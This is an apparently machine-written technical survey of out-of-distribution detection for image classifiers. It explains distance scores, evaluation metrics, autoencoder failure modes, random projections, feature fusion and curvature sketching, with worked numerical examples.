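# Out-of-distribution detection in vision systems with compact random and learned features

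## What the detector does and why it need not redraw the image

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. In computer vision the model is usually an image classifier, and the detector runs beside it as a monitor. For each image the detector computes a single number, the anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score is too high. The classifier needs this monitor because it assigns every image a class from a fixed list, even when the image shows something outside the list.

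For example, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, trained a classifier on ten categories of plankton from the Baltic Sea and tested it on images from other categories, including bubbles and fibres. The classifier was accurate on the ten known categories, but it also assigned every unknown image to one of them, with a mean confidence of 0.71. Its confidence exceeded 0.90 for 28.0% of the unknown images. It consistently assigned particular unknown categories to particular known ones, so a survey that counted its labels would overstate the abundance of certain organisms.

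The usual confidence value is the largest softmax output. Softmax turns the classifier's raw class scores (the logits) $a_1,\dots,a_K$ into $e^{a_k}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$, and these numbers sum to one whatever the image contains. A value near one means that one class fits much better than the others, but all of them may still fit badly. Several papers trace this problem to training. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) points out that a model trained only on known classes has no mechanism to hold down its confidence on unknown ones, especially when their features resemble those of a known class. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-O, a test set for this failure. It consists of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Photographs were kept if ResNet-50, a common classifier, gave them high confidence, and the best were then chosen by hand. A confidence threshold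 does badly on ImageNet-O because the images were selected for high confidence, so the set shows that such images exist but gives little information about how often a camera will encounter them.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that the classifier ViT-B/16 describes an image by a vector of 768 numbers before it computes any class scores. This vector holds more information than confidence, which is a single number and, to first order, does not change when the vector changes slightly in 767 of the 768 directions. A detector that uses the vector itself can pick up those changes, but it can still miss errors. For ordinary mistakes on familiar classes, Shin and Kim found that feature-based OOD detectors did consistently worse than plain confidence.

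### Which images count as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD images come from a different one. The clearest case is a new class of object. An unseen dog breed is near-OOD for a dog-breed classifier because it closely resembles the training classes, while a chest X-ray is far-OOD. Far-OOD images are not always easy to detect. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports that several logit-based detectors performed worse, in some settings, on the most remote images.

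Under covariate shift, the images look different but the classes stay the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define it as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while the relation of labels to inputs, $p(y\mid x)$, stays fixed. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. They also distinguish inputs outside the system's intended operating conditions from inputs the model hasn't learned to handle. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the intended conditions, while a rare European sign is within them but may appear in too few training images for the model to have learned it.

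Whether a shift matters depends on the task. An object classifier's monitor should accept a known object on a strange background, but a scene classifier's monitor should flag that background. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and warns that researchers use "near OOD", "far OOD" and "domain shift" inconsistently. In medicine, "anomaly detection" mostly means finding disease in images of otherwise healthy tissue. That is a diagnostic task, whereas an OOD detector protects another model from unsuitable input.

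### From image to alarm

The system first resizes the image and passes it through the backbone, the network that turns an image into features. Most detectors then take the penultimate features, the vector just before the classifier's last layer. Krumpl and colleagues instead collect features from several depths of the network: they average each layer's output over all positions in the image, scale each resulting vector to length one, and join the vectors end to end. Next, a matrix compresses the long vector into a shorter one, with 512 entries in their default setting. They obtain the matrix by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the ID features vary most. Other detectors draw the matrix at random, and *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) goes further and leaves the feature extractor itself untrained. (Both methods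 bear the name PRISM, but they are different methods.)

The detector computes an anomaly score $s$ by comparing the compressed vector $z$ with statistics computed once, in advance, from a reference set of ID images. If $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the detector flags the image, and the system can pass it to a person or a fallback routine. Otherwise, the system uses the classifier's answer. Designers commonly set $\tau$ so that 95% of ID images pass, which requires no OOD images.

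Three scores recur throughout the field. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far $z$ lies from the reference mean $\mu$, relative to the spread of the reference data:

$$D_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the reference features. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 in the first gives a distance of 5, and the same deviation in the second gives 0.5. With several classes, the detector usually computes the distance to each class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes, and keeps the smallest distance. Inverting $\Sigma$ is unstable when there are few reference images or the features are nearly redundant, so implementations often add a small constant to its diagonal first.

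The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as one elliptical cloud. The nearest-neighbour distance makes no such assumption:

$$d_k(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest vector in the reference set. A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to a stray reference image. Shin and Kim use $k=100$ and search only among training images of the predicted class. They prefer this score because the shape of the cloud varies from one backbone to the next. The price is that the detector must store the reference vectors and search them for every new image.

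Cosine similarity compares directions only:

$$\cos(z,m)=\frac{z^\top m}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

with $m$ typically the mean feature vector of a class. One minus the largest similarity to any class serves as the anomaly score. The vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) have similarity 1, so length plays no part. That protects the score from harmless changes of scale, but it can also discard evidence. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured shorter feature vectors for OOD images than for ID images, a fact that will matter again below.

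### Measuring a detector on ten scores

In a small example, six in-distribution (ID) images have anomaly scores of 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.6, and four out-of-distribution (OOD) images have scores of 2.1, 3.0, 4.2 and 5.5. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image. The OOD image at 2.1 scores higher than four ID images, the one at 3.0 scores higher than five, and the other two score higher than all six. That is 21 of the 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875, compared with an average of 0.5 for random scores.

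FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Accepting five of the six ID images would give only 83%, so the threshold must accept all six, which puts it at 3.6. Two of the four OOD images score below 3.6, so FPR95 is 50%. Without the ID image at 3.6, the threshold would drop to 2.4 and FPR95 to 25%, while AUROC would change much less, from 0.875 to 0.95. FPR95 therefore depends heavily on the ID images with the highest scores, and a deployed monitor has the same problem.

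An AUROC below 50% means that the score tends to rank images the wrong way round. Krumpl and colleagues report an AUROC of 39.99% for softmax confidence on PhaKIR, a benchmark of endoscopic video. The classifier tended to be more confident on out-of-distribution images than on in-distribution ones.

Papers differ in which class they count as positive, so their FPR95 values may not be directly comparable. The definition above treats ID images as positive. Chen and colleagues treat unknown images as positive and set the threshold where the detector catches 95% of them. In the toy list, that means catching all four OOD images, so the detector must flag every score of 2.1 or higher. It then also flags the ID images at 2.4 and 3.6, giving a false positive rate of 33% instead of 50%. The AUROC stays at 0.875 provided that the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels. The choice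 also matters in practice. In the plankton study, thresholds that caught 95% of unknown images distorted the estimated communities on all three datasets, mainly because the detector rejected too many genuine members of known groups.

### Redrawing the image with an autoencoder

An older approach uses an autoencoder instead of a classifier. An encoder $E$ compresses the image $x$ into a short latent vector, and a decoder $D$ redraws the image from that vector. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the error $\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2$ on ID images only, and the same error is the anomaly score at test time. The method needs no labels and works even with only one class of normal image, but it requires a decoder that can produce every pixel.

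For the score to work, the autoencoder must redraw ID images well and OOD images badly. Training directly targets only the first condition, because the loss never involves an OOD image. Zhou explains that the second holds when the encoder maps an OOD image to a latent vector typical of ID images, because the decoder then produces something that looks like an ID image and the error is large. If the latent vector lands elsewhere, a large error is not guaranteed. The simplest example is a completely black image, which an autoencoder without additive bias terms redraws perfectly because it maps zeros to zeros.

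In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) measured the failure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained each autoencoder on a single digit. The one trained on zeros redrew some other digits with less error than it made on at least 48% of the zeros in the test set. With eights as the ID class, reconstruction error gave an AUROC of 0.778 and a false positive rate of 0.998 at a true positive rate of 95%. Their precision-recall figures suggest that the other digits were the positive class. If so, a threshold that caught 95% of the other digits would have rejected almost every eight.

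Adding the Mahalanobis distance of the latent vector lowered that rate to 0.625. Doing so helped for most digits, but for fives it raised the rate from 0.272 to 0.656 at the latent size that worked best for plain reconstruction.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that a linear autoencoder at its optimum redraws every point in a certain flat subspace without error, including points arbitrarily far from the training data. ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, can behave the same way outside the range of the data. To test this on images, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, picked a latent point away from the training data, and decoded it. The resulting image resembled none of the three digits, yet the autoencoder redrew it with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-redrawn normal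 image.

This example is constructed, so we cannot infer from it how often a camera would produce such an image. Bouman and Heskes also found that the problem appeared only with some random seeds and choices of digits. This offers little reassurance to a user who has only ID data, because they cannot tell from those data whether their trained autoencoder has the problem.

An autoencoder with enough capacity can learn to copy its input, and the evidence is mixed on whether a narrower latent space prevents this. The autoencoder of Bouman and Heskes had only two latent dimensions and still failed. *Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, copied house-number photographs from the SVHN set, and that sparsity and regularisation did not prevent this. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning rather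 than for images, repeats the warning that expressive autoencoders can redraw OOD inputs with low error.

Zhou offers the most developed version of the reply, called layerwise semantic reconstruction. The method freezes a trained classifier and reconstructs its penultimate feature vector $v$ instead of the image. The encoder is one linear layer followed by softmax, and a classification loss pushes the latent vectors of ID images towards confident predictions, which confines them to a small region. This region is too small to hold enough information to recover $v$ in one step. Zhou therefore trains two decoders, one to undo the softmax and one to undo the linear layer, so that each has to recover only what a single layer lost. The final score combines the confidence of the latent vector with both reconstruction errors, each divided by the length of the vector being reconstructed.

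An ablation, which changes one component at a time, shows where the improvement came from. It used CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) as the ID data, a Wide-ResNet as the backbone, and images from TinyImageNet and LSUN as the OOD data. The entries are AUROC in percent.

| Version of the detector | TinyImageNet, cropped | TinyImageNet, resized | LSUN, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraws the image | 89.2 | 89.4 | 70.0 |
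| Reconstructs features, plain error | 36.7 | 80.1 | 7.5 |
| Divides the error by feature length | 98.6 | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| Restricts the latent space by classification loss | 99.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Full layerwise method | 99.4 | 98.4 | 99.0 |

The collapse in the second row occurs because OOD images have short feature vectors, which keep the plain error small. Correcting for length brought most of the gain. The tighter latent space and the layering added about one to three points, which supports the reply, but the effect it describes accounts for less of the success than the theory suggests. The method also depends on the backbone. It works best without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. For a second network, Dense-BC, dropping that penalty cut classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%. With Dense-BC trained on CIFAR-10, the method accepted 14.6% of resized LSUN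 images at the usual threshold, compared with 0.8% for a rival method using an ensemble of five classifiers.

### The feature residual is a matrix product

Zhou's detector no longer redraws the image, but it still trains decoders. The feature residual dispenses with those as well. Let the columns of $W$ be the $d$ principal directions of the ID features, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The compressed vector is $u=W^\top(z-\mu)$, and the residual is whatever the principal directions leave over:

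$$r=(z-\mu)-Wu,\qquad \lVert r\rVert^2=\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2-\lVert u\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector before compression. Suppose it has two entries, the single principal direction is the diagonal, and $z-\mu=(3,1)$. The squared length of $z-\mu$ is 10, of which 8 lies along the diagonal, so the squared residual is 2. The detector needs one matrix product and a subtraction. Krumpl and colleagues tested a detector that used both this residual and a Mahalanobis distance, and it added less than 1% to inference time at batch sizes of 16 and above.

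Papers often call $\lVert r\rVert$ a reconstruction error, because $\mu+Wu$ is the best approximation to $z$ that the $d$ stored coordinates allow. The term can cause confusion with autoencoders, but no decoder produces pixels here, and the detector does not need to recover image details that the backbone has discarded. PCA does share one weakness with autoencoders, since the linear proof of Bouman and Heskes covers both. The residual does not measure deviation along the principal directions, however large. In the example, $z-\mu=(100,100)$ lies far from any ordinary ID vector but has a residual of exactly zero. A detector needs a distance inside the subspace to catch such deviations.

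## Random linear projections

The matrix $W$ in the feature residual comes from a principal component analysis of the reference set. A random projection instead uses a matrix $R$ that the designer draws once, without looking at any data. In the simplest version, $R$ has $k$ rows and one column for each entry of the feature vector $z$, and its entries are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance $1/k$. The detector stores $Rz$ for each reference image and measures distances between these shorter vectors.

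These distances approximate the original ones. Let $v$ be the difference between two feature vectors. Each entry of $Rv$ has variance $\lVert v\rVert^2/k$, so the $k$ squared entries add up, on average, to the original squared distance $\lVert v\rVert^2$. The sum has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/k}$, which is about 6% for $k=512$. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes that random signs, $\pm1/\sqrt{k}$, also work in place of normal entries. Wójcik (2018), in *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks*, describes a version in which about two thirds of the entries are zero, so the multiplication requires less computation.

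### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

A nearest-neighbour detector looks for the smallest of many distances, so a few badly distorted ones can affect it even if most are accurate. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which the mathematicians William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984, limits the worst distortion in a fixed set of $n$ points. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If

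$$k\ \ge\ \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3},$$

then there is a linear map $f$ into $k$ dimensions such that every pair of points $u,v$ in the set satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2\ \le\ \lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert^2\ \le\ (1+\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2 .$$

The original number of dimensions does not appear in the bound, and $n$ enters only through its logarithm.

The proof draws the map at random. For any given pair of points, the map violates the inequality with probability at most $2/n^2$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the probability that it violates the inequality for at least one of them is at most $1-1/n$. A single draw therefore succeeds with probability at least $1/n$, which proves that a suitable map exists, but this bound is too weak to justify relying on one draw. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that a slightly larger $k$ makes a single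 draw reliable.

The ImageNet training set, on which many backbones learn their features, has $n=1{,}281{,}167$ images, so $4\ln n\approx 56.25$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the denominator is 0.00467, and the bound requires about 12,050 dimensions. The table also gives the $k$ at which the same calculation guarantees a 99% chance of success on the first draw. The last column shows how much larger one distance must be than another for their order to be guaranteed after projection.

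| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Dimensions from the bound | Dimensions for 99% success | Difference that keeps the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,050 | 14,030 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 1,560 | 1,820 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 675 | 785 | 73% |

*Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) writes the bound as $8\ln n/\varepsilon^2$, without the cubic term. The two forms nearly agree when $\varepsilon$ is small, but at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ this one gives 450 dimensions instead of 675.

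The penultimate features of ResNet-50 have 2,048 entries. Under the bound, the projected vector would be almost six times as long as the original at a tolerance of 0.1, and only about a quarter shorter at 0.3. At 512 dimensions, the default length of the PCA vectors in Krumpl and colleagues' detector, the bound would allow a random projection to distort squared distances by about 60%. Below 338 dimensions, it gives no guarantee for a set of this size. A better-designed matrix would not help much because, as Wójcik notes, no linear method can guarantee a better growth rate than $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ without prior knowledge of the data.

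A compact random projection must therefore rely on structure in the data that the lemma does not assume. The gap between ID and OOD images may be much larger than the distortion, or the ID features may lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. To preserve all distances within a subspace, $k$ has to grow with the subspace's dimension but not with the number of images in it. Whether either kind of structure is present depends on the backbone and dataset, so the designer has to check by experiment.

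The calculation extends to a test image outside the fixed set. The new image adds $n$ distances, one to each reference image. With $k$ from the bound, each fails with probability at most $2/n^2$, so all of them hold with probability at least $1-2/n$. This argument requires that the image was chosen without knowledge of $R$, so it does not cover inputs built to defeat a known projection.

The lemma also does not imply that OOD images lie far from the reference set before projection. Suppose the backbone places an image of an unseen dog breed at distance 1.0 from its nearest reference vector, and a typical image of a known breed at 0.9. Even if the projection preserved both distances exactly, the detector would have almost no basis for telling the two images apart. A projection with a tolerance of 0.3 could even reverse the order of the distances.

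### The Mahalanobis distance gains nothing

The Mahalanobis distance already takes account of the spread of the data in every direction, and an invertible matrix $A$ does not change it at all. If every feature vector $z$ becomes $Az$, the mean becomes $A\mu$ and the covariance matrix becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. The squared distance is then

$$(z-\mu)^\top A^\top\,(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}A\,(z-\mu)=(z-\mu)^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}A\,(z-\mu)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

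It makes no difference whether somebody designed $A$ or drew it at random.

In the earlier example of two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 10, an image that deviated by 5 in the first feature alone had a distance of 5. If we replace the two features with their sum and difference, the image deviates by 5 in both new features, which are strongly correlated, and its distance is still exactly 5. If the detector keeps only the sum, the distance drops to 0.50, because the sum also includes the second feature's variation and so has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{101}\approx10.05$.

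This can happen with any projection to fewer dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance equals the largest standardized deviation that any single direction $w$ can show:

$$D_M(z)=\max_{w\neq 0}\ \frac{\lvert w^\top(z-\mu)\rvert}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}$$

After a projection $R$, the only available directions are combinations of the rows of $R$, so the maximum cannot rise. The AUROC need not fall when the maximum does, since the distances of ID images shrink too. Although the projection adds no information, the AUROC may even improve when there are few reference images, because a smaller covariance matrix is easier to estimate.

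*How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* states the same invariance and lists its limits. The invariance does not generally hold when the projection loses dimensions, when the map is nonlinear, or when the detector adds a constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$. This is why untrained networks apply a nonlinear function after the random matrix. The effect of the added constant depends on how $A$ scales the features, so a pure rotation, which leaves the scale unchanged, still preserves the score.

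For the exact score, a random linear map can reduce computation or lose information. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2020) measured this trade-off in *SUOD* on general outlier detection, without a neural backbone. They reduced four datasets to two thirds of their dimensions and ran three distance- or angle-based detectors. On the MNIST digits, a nearest-neighbour detector took 7.13 seconds with all features and 4.11 seconds after a random projection, with an AUROC of 0.84 both times. Keeping a random two thirds of the original features cut the time to 3.33 seconds, but the AUROC fell to 0.77. Each row of a random projection mixes all the features, so no feature disappears completely.

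PCA did as well as the random matrix in that test, with an AUROC of 0.84 in 3.92 seconds. Dense random and PCA matrices of the same size take the same amount of computation to apply to a new image, so the random one saves time only during set-up, by avoiding the need to compute principal directions. Zhao and colleagues also warn that projection can harm detectors that examine features one at a time, such as histogram methods. The compression in these tests was mild, so they provide little evidence about reducing 2,048 dimensions to 100. *Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* (2026) also uses random projection to reduce the memory and time needed to compare patches from many scans.

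### Random projection outlyingness

The formula with the maximum over all directions suggests another detector: draw many random directions, measure how unusual the image looks along each, and keep the largest value. This score is the random projection outlyingness, which Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, combined with a trained network. For a set $U$ of random directions of length one,

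$$O(z)=\max_{u\in U}\ \frac{\lvert u^\top z-\operatorname{med}(u^\top Z)\rvert}{\operatorname{MAD}(u^\top Z)}$$

where $Z$ contains the reference vectors, med is the median, and MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the reference values from their own median.

Using medians makes the score less sensitive to a few anomalies in the reference set. For example, if the reference values along one direction are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, their median is 3. Their distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 7, so the MAD is 1, and a new image at 8 scores (8 − 3)/1 = 5. With the mean (4) and standard deviation (3.16), the same image would score only 1.27, because the stray value at 10 inflates both.

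If $U$ contained every possible direction, the formula with means and standard deviations would give exactly the Mahalanobis distance. A finite set of random directions gives only a lower bound, which is loose in high dimensions. MNIST images, for example, have 784 pixels. Among 1,000 random directions in that space, the one closest to any given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.12 with it. If an anomaly shows along one direction, the detector will therefore measure only a small fraction of it.

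The deep variant therefore shortens the vectors first. A trained encoder maps each image to 32 numbers (128 for CIFAR-10), and the method then measures the image's outlyingness along 1,000 fixed random directions. Training adjusts the encoder to keep the outlyingness of ID images small. Bauw and colleagues found that averaging over the directions worked better than taking the maximum, both in training and as the final score. They compared the method with Deep SVDD, which trains the same kind of encoder to place all normal images close to a single centre.

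Their experiments treated one to four randomly chosen classes as normal and the rest as anomalies, with 30 repetitions. The entries are mean AUROC in percent.

| Dataset and number of normal classes | Outlyingness of raw pixels | Deep SVDD | Deep outlyingness, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 84.6 | 88.6 | 90.1 |
| MNIST, 4 | 66.5 | 78.9 | 78.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 91.1 |
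| Fashion-MNIST, 4 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 57.6 | 64.2 | 63.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 51.9 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

The encoder accounts for most of the improvement over raw pixels. With the same encoder architecture, the random directions changed the AUROC by −1.0 to +1.5 points relative to a plain distance from the centre, while the standard deviations across repetitions were 4 to 9 points. On CIFAR-10 with four normal classes, every method was close to chance. The training epoch was selected by AUROC on validation data, which requires labelled anomalies that a user with only ID images would not have.

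### Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion

Random matrices have a different use when a detector combines several layers of a network. The layers produce vectors of different lengths, which cannot be added directly. *Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, solves this by projecting every layer's vector up into a common space of 10,000 dimensions. The method uses a trained classifier without modifying it.

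1. For each layer $l$, take the largest value of each channel over all positions in the image, and subtract the layer's average over the training set. This gives a vector $v_l$ with one entry per channel.
2. Multiply $v_l$ by a fixed random matrix $P_l$ with 10,000 rows. The matrix is semi-orthogonal, meaning that $P_l^\top P_l=I$.
3. Add the results over all layers to get one descriptor for the image, $y=\sum_l P_l v_l$.
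4. Add the descriptors of all training images of class $c$ to get a class descriptor $d_c$.
5. For a new image, compute the angle between $y$ and each $d_c$. The smallest angle is the anomaly score.

Because each matrix is semi-orthogonal, $(P_l a)^\top(P_l b)=a^\top b$ for any two vectors $a$ and $b$, so the projection preserves lengths and angles within a layer exactly, where the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma would allow some distortion. The randomness matters only between layers. In 10,000 dimensions, two random vectors are almost certain to be within 5 degrees of a right angle, so the contributions of different layers barely interfere when the detector adds them. The inner product of two descriptors is therefore close to $\sum_l v_l^\top v'_l$, the value the detector would get by concatenating the layer vectors. Layers with large activations count for more because the method, unlike that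 of Krumpl and colleagues, doesn't scale the layers to equal length.

Wilson and colleagues tested the method on a Wide-ResNet with 76 layer outputs. They built the class descriptors from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, used its 10,000 test images as ID data, and took OOD images from eleven other datasets. Ten of these were far-OOD, such as house numbers, digits and textures, and one, CIFAR-100, was near-OOD. The table gives the AUROC in percent for some of these datasets. Gram is a competing detector that stores products between pairs of channels in each layer.

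| OOD data | Feature fusion | Gram | Softmax confidence | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| MNIST (digits) | 99.6 | 99.97 | 89.4 | 90.6 |
| LSUN, cropped | 96.2 | 98.1 | 95.7 | 97.1 |
| Textures | 94.5 | 98.2 | 92.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 87.8 | 87.3 |
| Average of all eleven | 96.2 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 94.9 |

Feature fusion had the higher average but scored 12 points below plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-100. The preprint version, *Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2021), includes the reverse experiment, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. Feature fusion again scored higher on average (93.2 to 83.6) but lower on the near-OOD set (65.7 to 80.9).

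The random projection probably did not cause this. When Wilson and colleagues applied the same method to a classifier whose training had pushed the features of different classes towards right angles, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 75.4 to 90.7. Only the backbone's training had changed. In the standard classifier, the features of CIFAR-100 images were evidently close to those of CIFAR-10 images, and the projection preserved that closeness.

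Wilson and colleagues also trained a small network to separate the descriptors of ordinary training images from those of deliberately altered ones, but it was less dependable than the angle. It scored nearly 100% on several far-OOD sets, but only 84.8% on house numbers, where the angle had reached 99.4%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the preprint reports 54.1% for the trained detector on house numbers and 99.2% for the angle. The network may have learned to recognise particular kinds of change that house numbers do not resemble.

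The method adds little running time, even though it makes each layer's vector longer. It needs one ordinary pass through the classifier, some matrix products and one angle per class. The full CIFAR-10 test set took 7.0 seconds, compared with 6.0 seconds for classification alone and 31.4 seconds for Gram. Set-up takes a single pass over the training data, with no training. The final descriptor is also shorter than it would be if the layers were joined end to end. Most layers of this network have 160, 320 or 640 channels, so joining 76 of them would give well over 10,000 numbers.

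Memory use is less favourable. By the same count, the projection matrices have more than 100 million entries in total if the detector stores them in full, compared with about 36 million weights in the classifier. Projecting to fewer dimensions would reduce the memory needed. In the preprint's comparison of ten random draws at each order of magnitude, using the specially trained classifier, performance rises up to about 1,000 dimensions. From there on, results barely differ between draws.

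The detector still needs a threshold. For the specially trained classifier, any angle between about 18 and 29 degrees worked reasonably well on all the far-OOD sets, but CIFAR-100, which is near-OOD, needed a much smaller one. A threshold tuned on far-OOD images would therefore miss many near-OOD images.

### Sketching the network's curvature

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) applies random matrices to the network's weights instead of its features. Its method, SCOD, measures how much small changes to the weights could alter the output for a new image while leaving the outputs for the training data almost unchanged. A large effect means the training data did little to determine the output for that image.

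The calculation uses the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the network's output distribution is to its weights. For a network with $N$ weights and $m$ outputs, one image has the Fisher matrix $LL^\top$, where $L$ is an $N\times m$ matrix of suitably scaled gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. Averaging over the $M$ training images gives the Fisher matrix of the dataset. Its eigenvectors $U$ with large eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the weight changes that would disturb the training predictions most. The score of a new image is

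$$\operatorname{Unc}(x)=\gamma^2\lVert L\rVert^2-\gamma^2\left\lVert \operatorname{diag}\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+1/(2M\gamma^2)}}\right)U^\top L\right\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the assumed size of the weight changes, and the norms are square roots of sums of squared entries. For a large eigenvalue the factor under the root is close to one. The score is then the squared length of the gradients minus the part that lies in the stored directions, just like the squared feature residual with gradients in place of features.

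For a network with ten million weights, the Fisher matrix has $10^{14}$ entries, so SCOD never forms it. During set-up, SCOD multiplies each training image's contribution to the matrix by random matrices with $T$ rows in total and adds up the results in a single pass over the data. It then recovers the $q$ leading eigenvectors from this sum, called the "sketch". The theoretically recommended value is $T=6q+4$, so 100 eigenvectors need 604 rows. For ten million weights, the sketch then has about six billion entries, or 24 gigabytes at four bytes each. The sketch for a large network can therefore exceed a graphics card's memory, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a version restricted to the last layers.

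Dropping the smaller eigenvalues can only raise the score, which Sharma and colleagues consider the safer error. This advantage largely disappears when a designer sets the threshold from in-distribution scores, because those scores rise too.

The evaluation of SCOD covered three regression tasks and three classification tasks. One regression task, TaxiNet, uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing. The network was trained on images from clear mornings, and the OOD images showed other times of day and other weather. Across all six tasks, SCOD gave the most informative scores among the methods that work on an already trained network, and it often matched an ensemble of five separately trained networks. It also works for regression models that output only a single estimate and so have no softmax confidence to threshold.

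On CIFAR-10, the version that used all layers did worse than softmax entropy, although its AUROC was still above 0.9. Using only the last 15% of the layers improved the result. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the early layers compute generic features that suit almost any natural image. This agrees with Wilson and colleagues' finding that early layers alone were less reliable detectors.

The random sketch is used only during set-up, so it does not remove the main computation at test time. To obtain $L$, the monitor has to run backpropagation once per output for every new image. That is manageable for a regression model with one or two outputs, but an exact calculation for a classifier with 1,000 classes would take 1,000 backward passes per image. Restricting the method to the last layers makes each pass shorter, but the monitor still needs software that can compute gradients, which many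 deployed systems leave out.

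## Untrained networks as feature extractors

The nonlinear function that an untrained network applies after each random matrix can change which images look unusual. Yi, Kim and colleagues study this effect in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*. Their networks use LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant $\alpha$, here 0.01.

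### How a nonlinear layer changes the score

LeakyReLU is a weighted sum of a number and its absolute value:

$$\sigma_\alpha(u)=\tfrac{1+\alpha}{2}\,u+\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\lvert u\rvert$$

Suppose that a feature has the same mean for normal images, $U_N$, and anomalous ones, $U_A$. The first term then contributes nothing to the difference between their mean outputs, which leaves

$$\mathbb E[\sigma_\alpha(U_A)]-\mathbb E[\sigma_\alpha(U_N)]=\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\bigl(\mathbb E\lvert U_A\rvert-\mathbb E\lvert U_N\rvert\bigr).$$

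If anomalies spread more widely around that mean and so have a larger average absolute value, LeakyReLU turns the extra spread into a shift of the mean.

For example, suppose the normal values are −1 and 1 and the anomalous values are −3 and 3, with both values in each group equally common. Both groups have mean zero. LeakyReLU turns the normal values into −0.01 and 1, with mean 0.495, and the anomalous values into −0.03 and 3, with mean 1.485, so the means now differ by 0.99.

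This shift alone does not make the anomalies easier to detect. Before LeakyReLU, every anomaly had a Mahalanobis distance of 3 and every normal image a distance of 1. Afterwards, the anomaly at 3 has a distance of 5.0, but the one at −3 has a distance of only 1.04, barely more than that of the normal images. The detector therefore needs many features, so that an anomaly LeakyReLU makes hard to detect in one feature can still be detected in another.

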